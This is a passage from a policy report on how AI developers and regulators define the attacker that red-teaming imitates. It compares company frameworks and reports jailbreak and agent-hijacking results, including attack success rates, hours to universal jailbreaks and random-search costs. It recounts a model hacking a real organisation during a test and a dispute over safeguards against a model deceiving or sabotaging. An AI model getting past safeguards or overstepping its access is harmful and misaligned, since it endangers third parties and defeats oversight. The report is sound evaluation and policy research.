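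Developers may describe the missing attackers in internal documents. Google tests its models against scenarios from its own threat modelling, and a hacking scenario would be hard to write without assuming some attacker. Microsoft guides its red-teaming with risk models that prioritise "specific scenarios, threat actors" and technical bottlenecks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, finds that most frameworks outline a systematic process for identifying extreme cyber risks. But outsiders who know that a company has a process still don't know which attacker it identified, and a regulator will find it hard to hold a company to a scenario that its framework doesn't include.

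Meta commits to considering the widest range of attackers. Its threat scenarios cover both state and non-state attackers, and distinguish those with high skill from those with low skill. Meta would break that commitment if, for instance, all its scenarios involved amateurs.

### Thieves, insiders and states

Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that cross its weapons, hacking or manipulation thresholds. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state to the second of RAND's security levels. One possible measure is red-teaming that simulates "advanced persistent threat" groups, the security industry's term for skilled intruders who stay inside a network for a long time. Many such groups work for governments, so Google's testers might imitate a state attacker even though Google doesn't promise that Security Level 2+ will stop one.

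Google accepts that a state might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. But it argues that automated defences and society's adaptation could limit the damage, so stronger security for such a model is probably not worth the lost innovation. Readers can see which attacker Google left out and why, even if they disagree with its judgement.

Google's reasoning about weapons is weaker because it assumes that the thief and the weapon-maker are the same person. Google argues that the people who would gain most from the model, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to be as capable of stealing it as RAND's third grade of attacker, which includes crime syndicates. But a syndicate could steal the weights and sell them, or an activist could publish them, and a group that could not have broken into Google would then have a private copy. Google acknowledges that a leak of such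 a model could be highly damaging.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends stronger security for models that speed up AI research. At the highest threshold for such models, where a model could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities, it recommends RAND's fourth security level but emphasises that the whole industry would have to adopt that level.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections that it first applied that month to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the security half of the standard as protecting model weights against "non-state threat actors". That half had previously excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. Anthropic changed it to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

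The changelog gives two reasons. In Anthropic's main scenario for biological weapons, many people get access to a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to that than theft. The company also judged that the few employees capable of stealing a model don't change the risk much. Both points are reasonable for an employee who wants a weapon for personal use, but less convincing for one who would leak the weights to the public, since a single leak gives everybody access. The excluded group might also be larger than it sounds, because hundreds of people, some of them outside Anthropic, may have both an opportunity and a motive to take the weights.

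Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, so the exclusions probably still mark the minimum. For the policy's most advanced threshold, automated research, Anthropic recommends that the industry defend against users backed by top-tier states and against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including a company's own chief executive. Anthropic itself plans at that point to carry out ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It had chosen two such projects and begun work on them by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

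OpenAI's framework gives little detail about who might steal the company's model weights. OpenAI screens and trains staff, monitors them for unusual activity, encrypts the weights and requires more than one person to approve access. It also checks its security through red-teaming and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. The framework doesn't specify whether these specialists imitate a contractor or a foreign intelligence service.

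### Time, effort and stopping

None of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google documents in the table specifies how many weeks the attacker has, or when a red team that keeps failing may stop.

Google says its tests need to be conservative because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts anyone will try harder than Google does. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Neither company publishes how large a margin it allows for a more persistent attacker.

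Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had testers use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities and keep a sixfold buffer before a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", explaining that specific methods can go out of date. The newer rule was better in principle, because it tied the test to an attacker instead of an arbitrary percentage. But outsiders could have checked the percentage, whereas they would need to know whose efforts Anthropic had in mind to check the newer rule.

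One of Anthropic's current plans would be easier to measure. The company wants its own red team to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. If both groups worked on the same safeguards, the company could count what each found. Bounty hunters are an imperfect model of a terrorist group, since they work for prize money and follow the programme's rules, but they are outsiders and some are very persistent.

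Two companies that each report "three jailbreaks found" may have had very different results, because one jailbreak may produce a mildly rude answer while another unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. Developers and governments had not agreed on a scale for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so Anthropic proposed one.

### What the reports reveal

A framework describes tests in general. Developers report particular tests in system cards and similar documents, and their promises about the contents differ considerably.

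Meta promises the most useful details. It says its preparedness reports will describe how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, how much time and money they spent, and what access they had. A reader could use these details to compare the testers with an attacker. But as in NIST's draft guidance on misuse, the details describe the red team, not the attacker it imitates.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from the first half of 2026, finds the model's remaining risks acceptable for deployment "within Meta AI", the company's own assistant. That finding doesn't cover someone with a private copy of the weights. Meta's framework gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example of a change that would require an updated report.

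OpenAI promises to document the results of its risk assessments and to publish details in system cards or other reports. But it says only that it "may" ask external experts to stress-test safeguards when a model approaches a new tier, so it could release such a model without outside testing and still follow its framework.

Anthropic publishes system cards with new model families and separate risk reports every three to six months. Its policy requires the risk reports to specify the threats the company considered and discuss how well its safeguards work, but not to state how long a red team worked. The reports may also omit sensitive material. Anthropic redacts its safety roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, and an attacker's assumed budget or time could be sensitive for the same reason. The policy requires outside review of a nearly complete version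 of a risk report when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees that helps oversee Anthropic, requests it.

Outside testers' access also limits whom they can imitate. Anthropic says that external evaluations use its developer interface, while its own staff test models on the company's infrastructure. An outside team using that interface can imitate a customer who automates thousands of requests, but not a thief who retrains a stolen copy of the model.

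*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the stronger security level but concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. For example, when Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider, among other factors, whether a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. If so, Google may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. This is in tension with SB 53, which doesn't let a developer discount dangerous information merely because another company's model provides it.

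### GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards at this level against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

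OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It said that its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

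The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce terms that a company wrote for itself. OpenAI drafted the sentence, applied it and then explained what it had meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project. But a safety framework isn't a contract with the public, and courts tend to read rules that carry penalties narrowly, so a judge might hesitate to fine a company for following a plausible reading of its own document.

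OpenAI's reading would not have settled the case either, because someone would still have had to decide whether the model could work alone for long periods. OpenAI had no direct measure of this and relied on tests of related abilities. A regulator that doubted the result would have needed its own experts and access to the model. The attacker in this dispute was the model, and specifying how many hours it had to be able to work unsupervised would have given both sides something to check.

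A similar complaint would be harder to bring under the framework that OpenAI published three months later. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards for each model and uses "a holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a new tier. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the company decides what is acceptable. A critic would therefore have to show that OpenAI ignored its own conclusion, which may not be public.

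Companies can also avoid a breach by changing the text of their policies. OpenAI promises to publish and justify important changes within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter, since the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Like the audit in Illinois, the review doesn't cover whether those procedures made Anthropic's models safe.

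### An accident during a test

Some incidents raise questions about a framework without showing that anyone broke it. On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another organisation during a test. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes the incident. The model was attempting a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Meta's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Muse Spark then exploited a flaw in that organisation's real systems.

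The exercise was a capability assessment, meant to measure how well the model could hack a practice target. It also accidentally showed what the model would do with internet access that nobody had intended to give it, which is closer to a test of the model as an attacker. A report based only on the planned exercise would have misstated what the model had access to.

In its framework, Meta promises to promptly update a model's preparedness report if a change in circumstances, such as the model's involvement in "a major incident", materially alters the earlier risk assessment. An attack on an outside organisation seems to qualify as a major incident, but Meta could argue that the test environment was at fault and that its assessment of the model hadn't changed. The promise doesn't define "major", so Meta would again be the first to interpret the term.

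## How much does the assumed attacker change a test result?

The assumed attacker can greatly change a test result. In a US government test published in January 2025, existing attacks took control of an AI agent 11% of the time, while attacks developed for that agent succeeded 81% of the time. Later experiments varied the attacker's knowledge, persistence, skill and access. Several found gaps of similar size, but others found little or no gap. Two leading models of mid-2026 withstood both random attacks and attacks by an experienced red-teamer, and a laboratory trial in biology found no clear difference between novices with AI models and novices with only the internet.

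### Attacks made for the target

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the January 2025 test, which the centre ran under its old name, the US AI Safety Institute. An AI agent uses tools such as email on a person's behalf, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in something it will read, such as a message or a web page. The testers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces and accounts. Their agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

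The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated office and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same, but the attackers had put more work into this target. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's system.

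*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hijacking. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had typically tested against a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated method. When the attacker could see the result of each attempt and revise the next one, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against one defence rose from 2% to 96%. A filter that did somewhat better still failed 71% of the time.

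The researchers also varied what the attacker knew about one defence. An automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of its design. A former employee who knew the design would therefore have had an advantage over an outsider, but keeping the design secret gave little protection.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much breaking it would cost. A developer therefore can't tell from their results whether a novice with $30,000 would succeed.

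### Attempts and hours

CAISI also tested the effect of repeating an attack. It took five malicious tasks, such as sending a stranger the user's login code, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

That rise is smaller than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Some attacks must have failed nearly every time the testers tried them. A developer therefore can't reliably calculate a persistent attacker's success rate from a single-attempt rate, and has to test repeated attempts.

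The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures persistence in hours. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get two models to answer requests about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, which was released six months later. Both tests used expert attackers, so the difference reflects better safeguards. But whether a model passes also depends on when the red team stops. A team that stopped after an hour would have failed only the first model, while a team that continued for a full day would have failed both.

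By then AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A verdict of "broken" or "not broken" would have made them all look equally weak, and only the hours it took to find each jailbreak distinguished them.

The time needed for a jailbreak also depends on the attacker's aim. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put much of their effort into preventing biological misuse, so a good test result there is little evidence of how well a model resists other attacks.

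The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives about the same time. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem.

All these times are hours of expert work. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but it doesn't estimate how much longer.

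### One expert against random search

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, comes close to isolating the effect of attacker skill. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources. A computer combined them at random to produce 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

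| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's hit rate was about 12 times that of the random attacks for Grok and about 26 times for Gemini. A tester who tried ten of the random attacks on Gemini would have found no universal jailbreak about 83% of the time.

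The expert did better than random attacks on the two vulnerable models, but both succeeded most in the same fields. A weak test may therefore correctly identify the worse model while badly understating how easy both are to misuse. Two models are too few to be sure of this.

Attackers also do not always need skill. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both sums are far below the novice's budget in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, although a novice would first need a toolkit like FAR.AI's.

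FAR.AI's tests, which produced the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Such attacks can work especially well against the best-defended models. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 records that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI countered those specific attacks before release, so FAR.AI faced different safeguards, and the two results don't show how much of the difference came from using a stronger attacker.

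People still outperformed automated attackers in 2025. On a selection of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in an online competition collectively succeeded every time. In a separate competition that CAISI analysed, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts, about 600 each, and hijacked all 13 models at least once. Attacks that beat the most robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. An unskilled attacker could therefore reuse an attack that someone else developed against a more robust model.

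### Access

AISI found that attackers can break the safeguards on models with published weights much faster than those on well-defended closed models. Davies puts the difference at 15 times. This figure compares different models, so part of the gap may come from how much effort each developer put into safeguards. AISI also found that the safeguards on some poorly defended closed models broke about as fast as those on models with published weights. It doesn't report how long the same model's safeguards lasted with and without access to fine-tuning.

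The GPT-6 Astra tests show the effect of access more clearly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. AISI tested with the cyber safeguards switched off and notes that the results don't reflect public use. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, the company reports, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

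Astra therefore looks more dangerous than its predecessor in one test and safer in the other. The first result is more relevant to an attacker who has stolen the weights, and the second to one with an ordinary account. Someone who read only one result could be wrong about whether the risk had gone up or down.

### Novices and experts in biology

The biology experiments are capability assessments that measure how much a model helps people who are not trying very hard to defeat its safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited biology novices, 10 from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with a technical background and programming experience. The participants worked on difficult questions and computer tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest, either with several AI models from 2025 or with only the internet.

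Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also outscored experts who used only the internet on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. A developer that assumed only trained biologists could answer such questions would have badly misjudged who could be an attacker.

The comparison somewhat favored the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It also included no experts with AI, so it can't show whether a model adds more to a beginner or to a specialist, which a developer choosing between those two attackers would want to know. The novices were new to biology, but some had experience testing language models. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

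Laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to carry out procedures resembling those for producing a virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of procedures.

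Both studies assumed a novice and used models of about the same generation. They differed most in how they defined success, which was a correct answer on a screen in one study and a procedure that worked in the lab in the other. In an attacker specification, the definition of success is part of the attacker's aim.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AISI is more worried, and reports that in its own internal studies novices with access to a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks.

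### Limits of the measurements

Much of the best evidence, including CAISI's jump from 11% to 81%, comes from tests of hijacking, in which the user is the victim. But the California and New York laws mainly address users who want a weapon and models that act on their own. The same effort might produce a larger or smaller jump in a test of weapons safeguards.

Several of the systems are also old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from October 2024, and the biology studies used models from 2025. Safeguards have since improved on some models, and capabilities have improved a great deal, so the laboratory trial in particular is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

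Differences between testers and real attackers can bias a test result in either direction. Testers don't risk arrest, which probably makes them bolder, but few will spend a year on one target out of belief in a cause. Scoring errors also affect the result. FAR.AI's automated graders missed nearly a quarter of the successful responses that human reviewers identified, so its counts are probably too low.

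AISI cautions that its compliance measure doesn't capture whether a model's answers are accurate or whether a novice could understand them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested whether jailbreaks make answers worse, using 28 jailbreaks on five models. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but by only 7.1 points for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. At the same success rate, an attacker therefore probably gets more useful help from a more capable model.

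Some tests should use a weaker attacker than the strongest one available. Attackers with unlimited computing power broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, and a test that nearly every model fails is little use for deciding which model to release. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. If most people likely to misuse a model are amateurs, a safeguard that stops them prevents real harm, and only a test with an amateur attacker would measure that benefit.

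### Reading a success rate on its own

Suppose a regulator receives a report that says a model refused 91.5% of harmful requests, the figure OpenAI gives for Astra, but doesn't describe the attacker. The regulator can infer that the safeguards sometimes fail. If the developer's earlier model scored lower on the same test, the regulator can also infer that refusals have improved against the attacks in that test.

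The regulator can't infer how likely a real attacker is to succeed. For someone who makes 25 attempts at a request, the chance could range from 8.5% if the model always repeats its first decision to about 89% if every attempt is independent. CAISI's results suggest that the actual chance is usually between these figures, unless the attacker adapts to the refusals or loses the account.

A high success rate for the tester is more informative than a low one. It shows that at least one person could break the safeguards, though the regulator would still need to know whether that person had an ordinary account or a copy of the model's weights. A low success rate might mean that the safeguards were strong or that the tester was weak.

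Comparing companies is harder still. In FAR.AI's two results for the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 2% and about 46% of attacks were universal jailbreaks. If two companies each reported one of these figures, the one reporting 2% would appear to have a much safer model.

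## Should the law define the attacker?

A law could require developers to state which attacker their tests imitate, or it could choose the attacker for them. Industry groups generally oppose detailed rules, arguing that AI changes too quickly. Researchers who study red-teaming more often complain that the practice is too loosely defined to serve as a basis for regulation. American nuclear regulation and European bank supervision both require companies to prepare for a described attacker, and neither puts the whole description in a statute. These two systems offer workable answers to several of the objections, though an attack on a power plant is easier to describe than the misuse of an AI model.

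### What goes wrong without a definition

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked whether red-teaming was concrete enough to be "the stuff of policy". They wrote three months after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and complained that the order's definition of red-teaming left open who should take part besides the developer and what resources they should have.

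They also examined six exercises, which tested Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude and the models at DEF CON. Most had a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, because developers hoped this would produce varied attacks. But some testers with little time kept testing whichever risk gave quick results. Harder risks could then go untested, although an attacker who wants a weapon would pursue that goal even if other harmful outputs were easier to get.

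The developers had no common standard for reporting these exercises. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output. Organisers usually disclosed what they had paid crowdsourced testers but not what they had spent on experts, whose tests came closest to a serious attack.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them. They offered a list of questions for anyone planning a test, including whether the testers' resources realistically match the attacker's, but they did not ask legislators to define the attacker.

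*Security practices in AI development* (2025) takes the complaint further, arguing that companies choose threat models according to their own safety preferences, so they can adjust red-teaming to suit themselves and then cite it whenever the public is worried. This argument about incentives doesn't show that any company deliberately chose a weak attacker, and some attackers in Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks are strong.

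*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds that AI red-teaming lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. In practice, testers mostly aim for coverage, which means finding as many of the ways a model could cause harm as possible. The paper argues for large public testing programmes run by third parties. These would probably improve coverage, but volunteers can find many kinds of failure without showing how hard a determined group would have to work to exploit one.

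*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores policies on a five-step scale, from no mention of red-teaming to comprehensive requirements with specific methods and scenarios. The California and New York laws would get the lowest mark. The scale is based on the assumption that more detail is better, which opponents of detailed rules dispute. A law could also get the highest mark by prescribing a detailed scenario that no real attacker would follow.

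When the law doesn't define the attacker, test results are harder to use. A buyer can't compare two companies that each "tested for biological risk", because they may have assumed different attackers. An Illinois auditor can check a test only against the developer's own promise, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. Requiring developers to disclose the attacker they assumed would let buyers compare tests, but disclosure alone wouldn't let the auditor reject a test for assuming a weak attacker.

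### The objections

The American Enterprise Institute's argument that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules has some support from nuclear regulation. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, proposed rewriting its security rules. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the rules "reflected the threats and technologies of the past".

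But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal (2026) would mostly remove instructions about how to defend a plant. Plants would no longer need a minimum of ten armed responders, a fixed level of lighting or 40 hours of on-the-job training for guards. They would still have to protect themselves against an attacker whom the NRC describes. Similarly, an AI law's description of an attacker, such as "a biology graduate with $30,000 and two months", would probably last longer than a required list of 500 test prompts, which would be out of date within months. The description would still need revision as the AI tools available to such a person improved.

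Developers can also argue that they know their own systems best. This is a good reason to let them choose test methods, as the California Chamber of Commerce urged when it warned that companies might get stuck with outdated ones. It is a weaker reason to let them choose the attacker, because a company can know its model well without knowing which groups are trying to misuse it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* finds that AI red teams commonly focus on the model alone and overlook easier ways to achieve the same goal. Intelligence agencies know more about real attackers, so the government could describe the attacker and let the company design the test.

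Publishing a specification might also help attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), a rule, leaves out the number of attackers, the size of their vehicle bombs and their exact weapons because of this risk. For AI, the most sensitive details are probably the attacker's budget and the point at which testers stop. A regulator could keep those figures confidential, but the public would then have to take them on trust.

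I think the strongest objection is that companies would prepare for the defined attacker and stop looking for others.

 

Majumdar and colleagues warn that AI red-teaming already concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects problems that emerge when models, users and their surroundings interact. Defining the attacker in law could narrow testing further. A law could reduce this risk by describing the attacker's skill and resources instead of listing attacks. A company can train its model to resist 500 known prompts, but someone with two months to attack it may try anything. The law could also require some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which the EU's code of practice for AI, described below, already requires.

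Legislators may also lack the evidence to choose an attacker well. Governor Newsom wanted rules based on evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, but the biology experiments have produced conflicting results on how much AI helps a novice. The NRC had similar trouble deciding how many attackers nuclear plants should prepare for. Several members of the public wanted about 19, the number who carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC replied that one official report had described the attacks as four separate hijackings, while the FBI had described them as a single act by four coordinated teams. The NRC settled the number with a statistical analysis and kept it secret.

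In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress let the NRC choose the number of attackers and gave it twelve factors to consider, such as suicide attacks, help from several employees and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant. A legislature could do the same for AI by listing what an agency must consider, such as fine-tuning access and stolen weights. The agency would still need evidence, but it would have more time and expertise to collect it than the legislature.

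### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the attacker in its rules the "design basis threat". According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, this is a general description of the people a nuclear plant must be able to defend against "with high assurance", and it has been in the regulations since 1979. Each plant designs its own defences, and the NRC reviews and approves the plans.

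Anyone can read the outline in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*. It describes attackers who want to sabotage the plant or steal nuclear material. They are well trained, including in military skills, and willing to kill or die. They know which equipment to attack, and someone inside may give them information or disable alarms. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, can arrive by land or water, and may come in several groups through several entrances. The outline also includes vehicle bombs, an internal threat and a cyberattack.

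The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation describes the attacker's aim, skill, knowledge, access and equipment, but not their number, money or time. Details such as specific weapons and ammunition are in "adversary characteristics documents", which only people with clearance and a need to know can read. The NRC reviews threats with intelligence and law enforcement agencies and can revise these documents without changing the regulation, as long as the revisions fit the regulation's wording. It can also act faster than normal rulemaking allows by issuing an order, as it did in April 2003 to require defenses against a stronger attacker. It added the general features of that order to the regulation four years later.

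Defining the attacker also limits what a company has to do. The NRC describes the attackers that a private security force "should reasonably have to defend" against. Its description doesn't include an attack from the air, and when the NRC proposed the rule, it considered airport and airline security the better protection. Google and Anthropic similarly leave attacks by the best-equipped nation-states out of their security commitments, but they decide for themselves where their responsibility ends.

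Mock attackers then test the defences in "force-on-force" exercises. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC has run these inspections since 1991, and after September 2001 it began holding them every three years instead of every eight. By 2028, it plans to have plant owners lead the exercises while it observes, so companies will have more influence over how well the mock attackers perform.

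The June 2026 proposal would make the definition matter even more. It would exempt owners from the remaining requirements in the main section on physical security if they showed that the defined attacker could not cause a radiation release above set limits, even with no guards and no action by operators. The exemption is reasonable if the defined attacker is realistic, but an outdated definition could exempt a vulnerable plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the real aim is to save owners money, and objects that some plants could rely entirely on local police. The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to about $1 billion over 30 years, nearly all for the industry.

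Several features of this system would not carry over to AI:

- A plant is a single place that attackers have to reach in person, and those who fail will probably die or go to prison. Someone who fails to jailbreak a chatbot can often open another account. The size of the group therefore matters less for AI than the number of attempts and the hours spent.
- A plant's guards stay between the attacker and the reactor. Once somebody has a copy of a model's weights, the developer has no way to guard that copy.
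- The NRC licenses every plant and has reviewed threats with intelligence agencies for decades. No American agency has that authority over AI developers.

### Banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, requires important financial companies to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", in which testers imitate attackers likely to target that particular company. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure, which applies mainly to the largest banks, payment companies, exchanges and insurers. For a bank, it works as follows:

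1. A public authority notifies the bank that it must run a test. The bank proposes which critical functions to include, and the authority approves the scope.
2. An outside intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank, why and how. It also looks for what those attackers could learn, such as staff passwords for sale online.
3. A small team inside the bank selects at least three attack scenarios from the provider's proposals. The authority approves the provider's report.
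4. The testers write a plan that identifies the simulated attacker in each scenario, with that attacker's intent, motivation and goals. The bank's team and the authority approve it.
5. The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks while its ordinary security staff know nothing about the test.

If the testers get stuck, the bank's team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the next stage. NIST's draft guidance on misuse suggests similar help for red teams that have less time than a real attacker. The active phase can end only when the bank's team, the intelligence provider, the testers and the authority's test managers all agree to end it.

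The procedure covers almost every part of an attacker specification except the attacker's budget. It also sets minimum experience for the outside testers a bank hires. Their manager normally needs at least five years in this kind of testing, and at least two colleagues need two years each.

DORA therefore leaves the choice of attacker to the bank, the provider and the authority, who use new intelligence to choose again for each test. They share information about the test only with those who need it, and use a code name where possible, because staff who expected an attack would be unusually alert. The authority receives a summary that includes the scenarios. The final certificate must give the number of days of active testing but doesn't have to describe the attacker the testers imitated.

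Secret testing would work well for AI developers. A safeguard test should measure whether the people who monitor accounts notice an attacker among millions of ordinary customers, and those people may behave differently if they know when the test starts.

A bank has up to six months to submit the scope of its test, intelligence gathering usually takes about four weeks, and the attack lasts at least 12 weeks, so the process can take around ten months. Few AI developers could wait that long before each release. They could instead undergo such a test periodically to check the company's defences as a whole, and use shorter tests for each model.

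AI developers also have less threat intelligence than banks. Criminals attack banks constantly, so an intelligence provider has real groups to profile, whereas far fewer people are known to have tried to build a weapon with AI. DORA lets a bank base no more than one of its selected scenarios on a speculative threat. An AI developer might have to base most of its scenarios on speculative threats, especially those in which the model itself is the attacker.

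### The EU code for AI

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list of signatories.

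The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats theft and misuse differently. To prevent theft, each developer must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any "other expected threat actors". The developer decides whether it expects an attack from a foreign intelligence service.

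Developers write scenarios for each serious misuse risk. Their tests must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in those scenarios. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example through better prompts, additional software or fine-tuning. If a scenario involves a funded team that can retrain the model, the testers must be able to get as much out of the model as that team could.

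A developer could write scenarios that involve only beginners, but the code would still require state-of-the-art elicitation in every case, so ten typed prompts would not be enough. The code treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations and gives examples of suitable qualifications for testers, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. Safeguards also have to withstand "adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. However, the requirement to match the attacker covers only skill with AI models, not laboratory skill, money or persistence.

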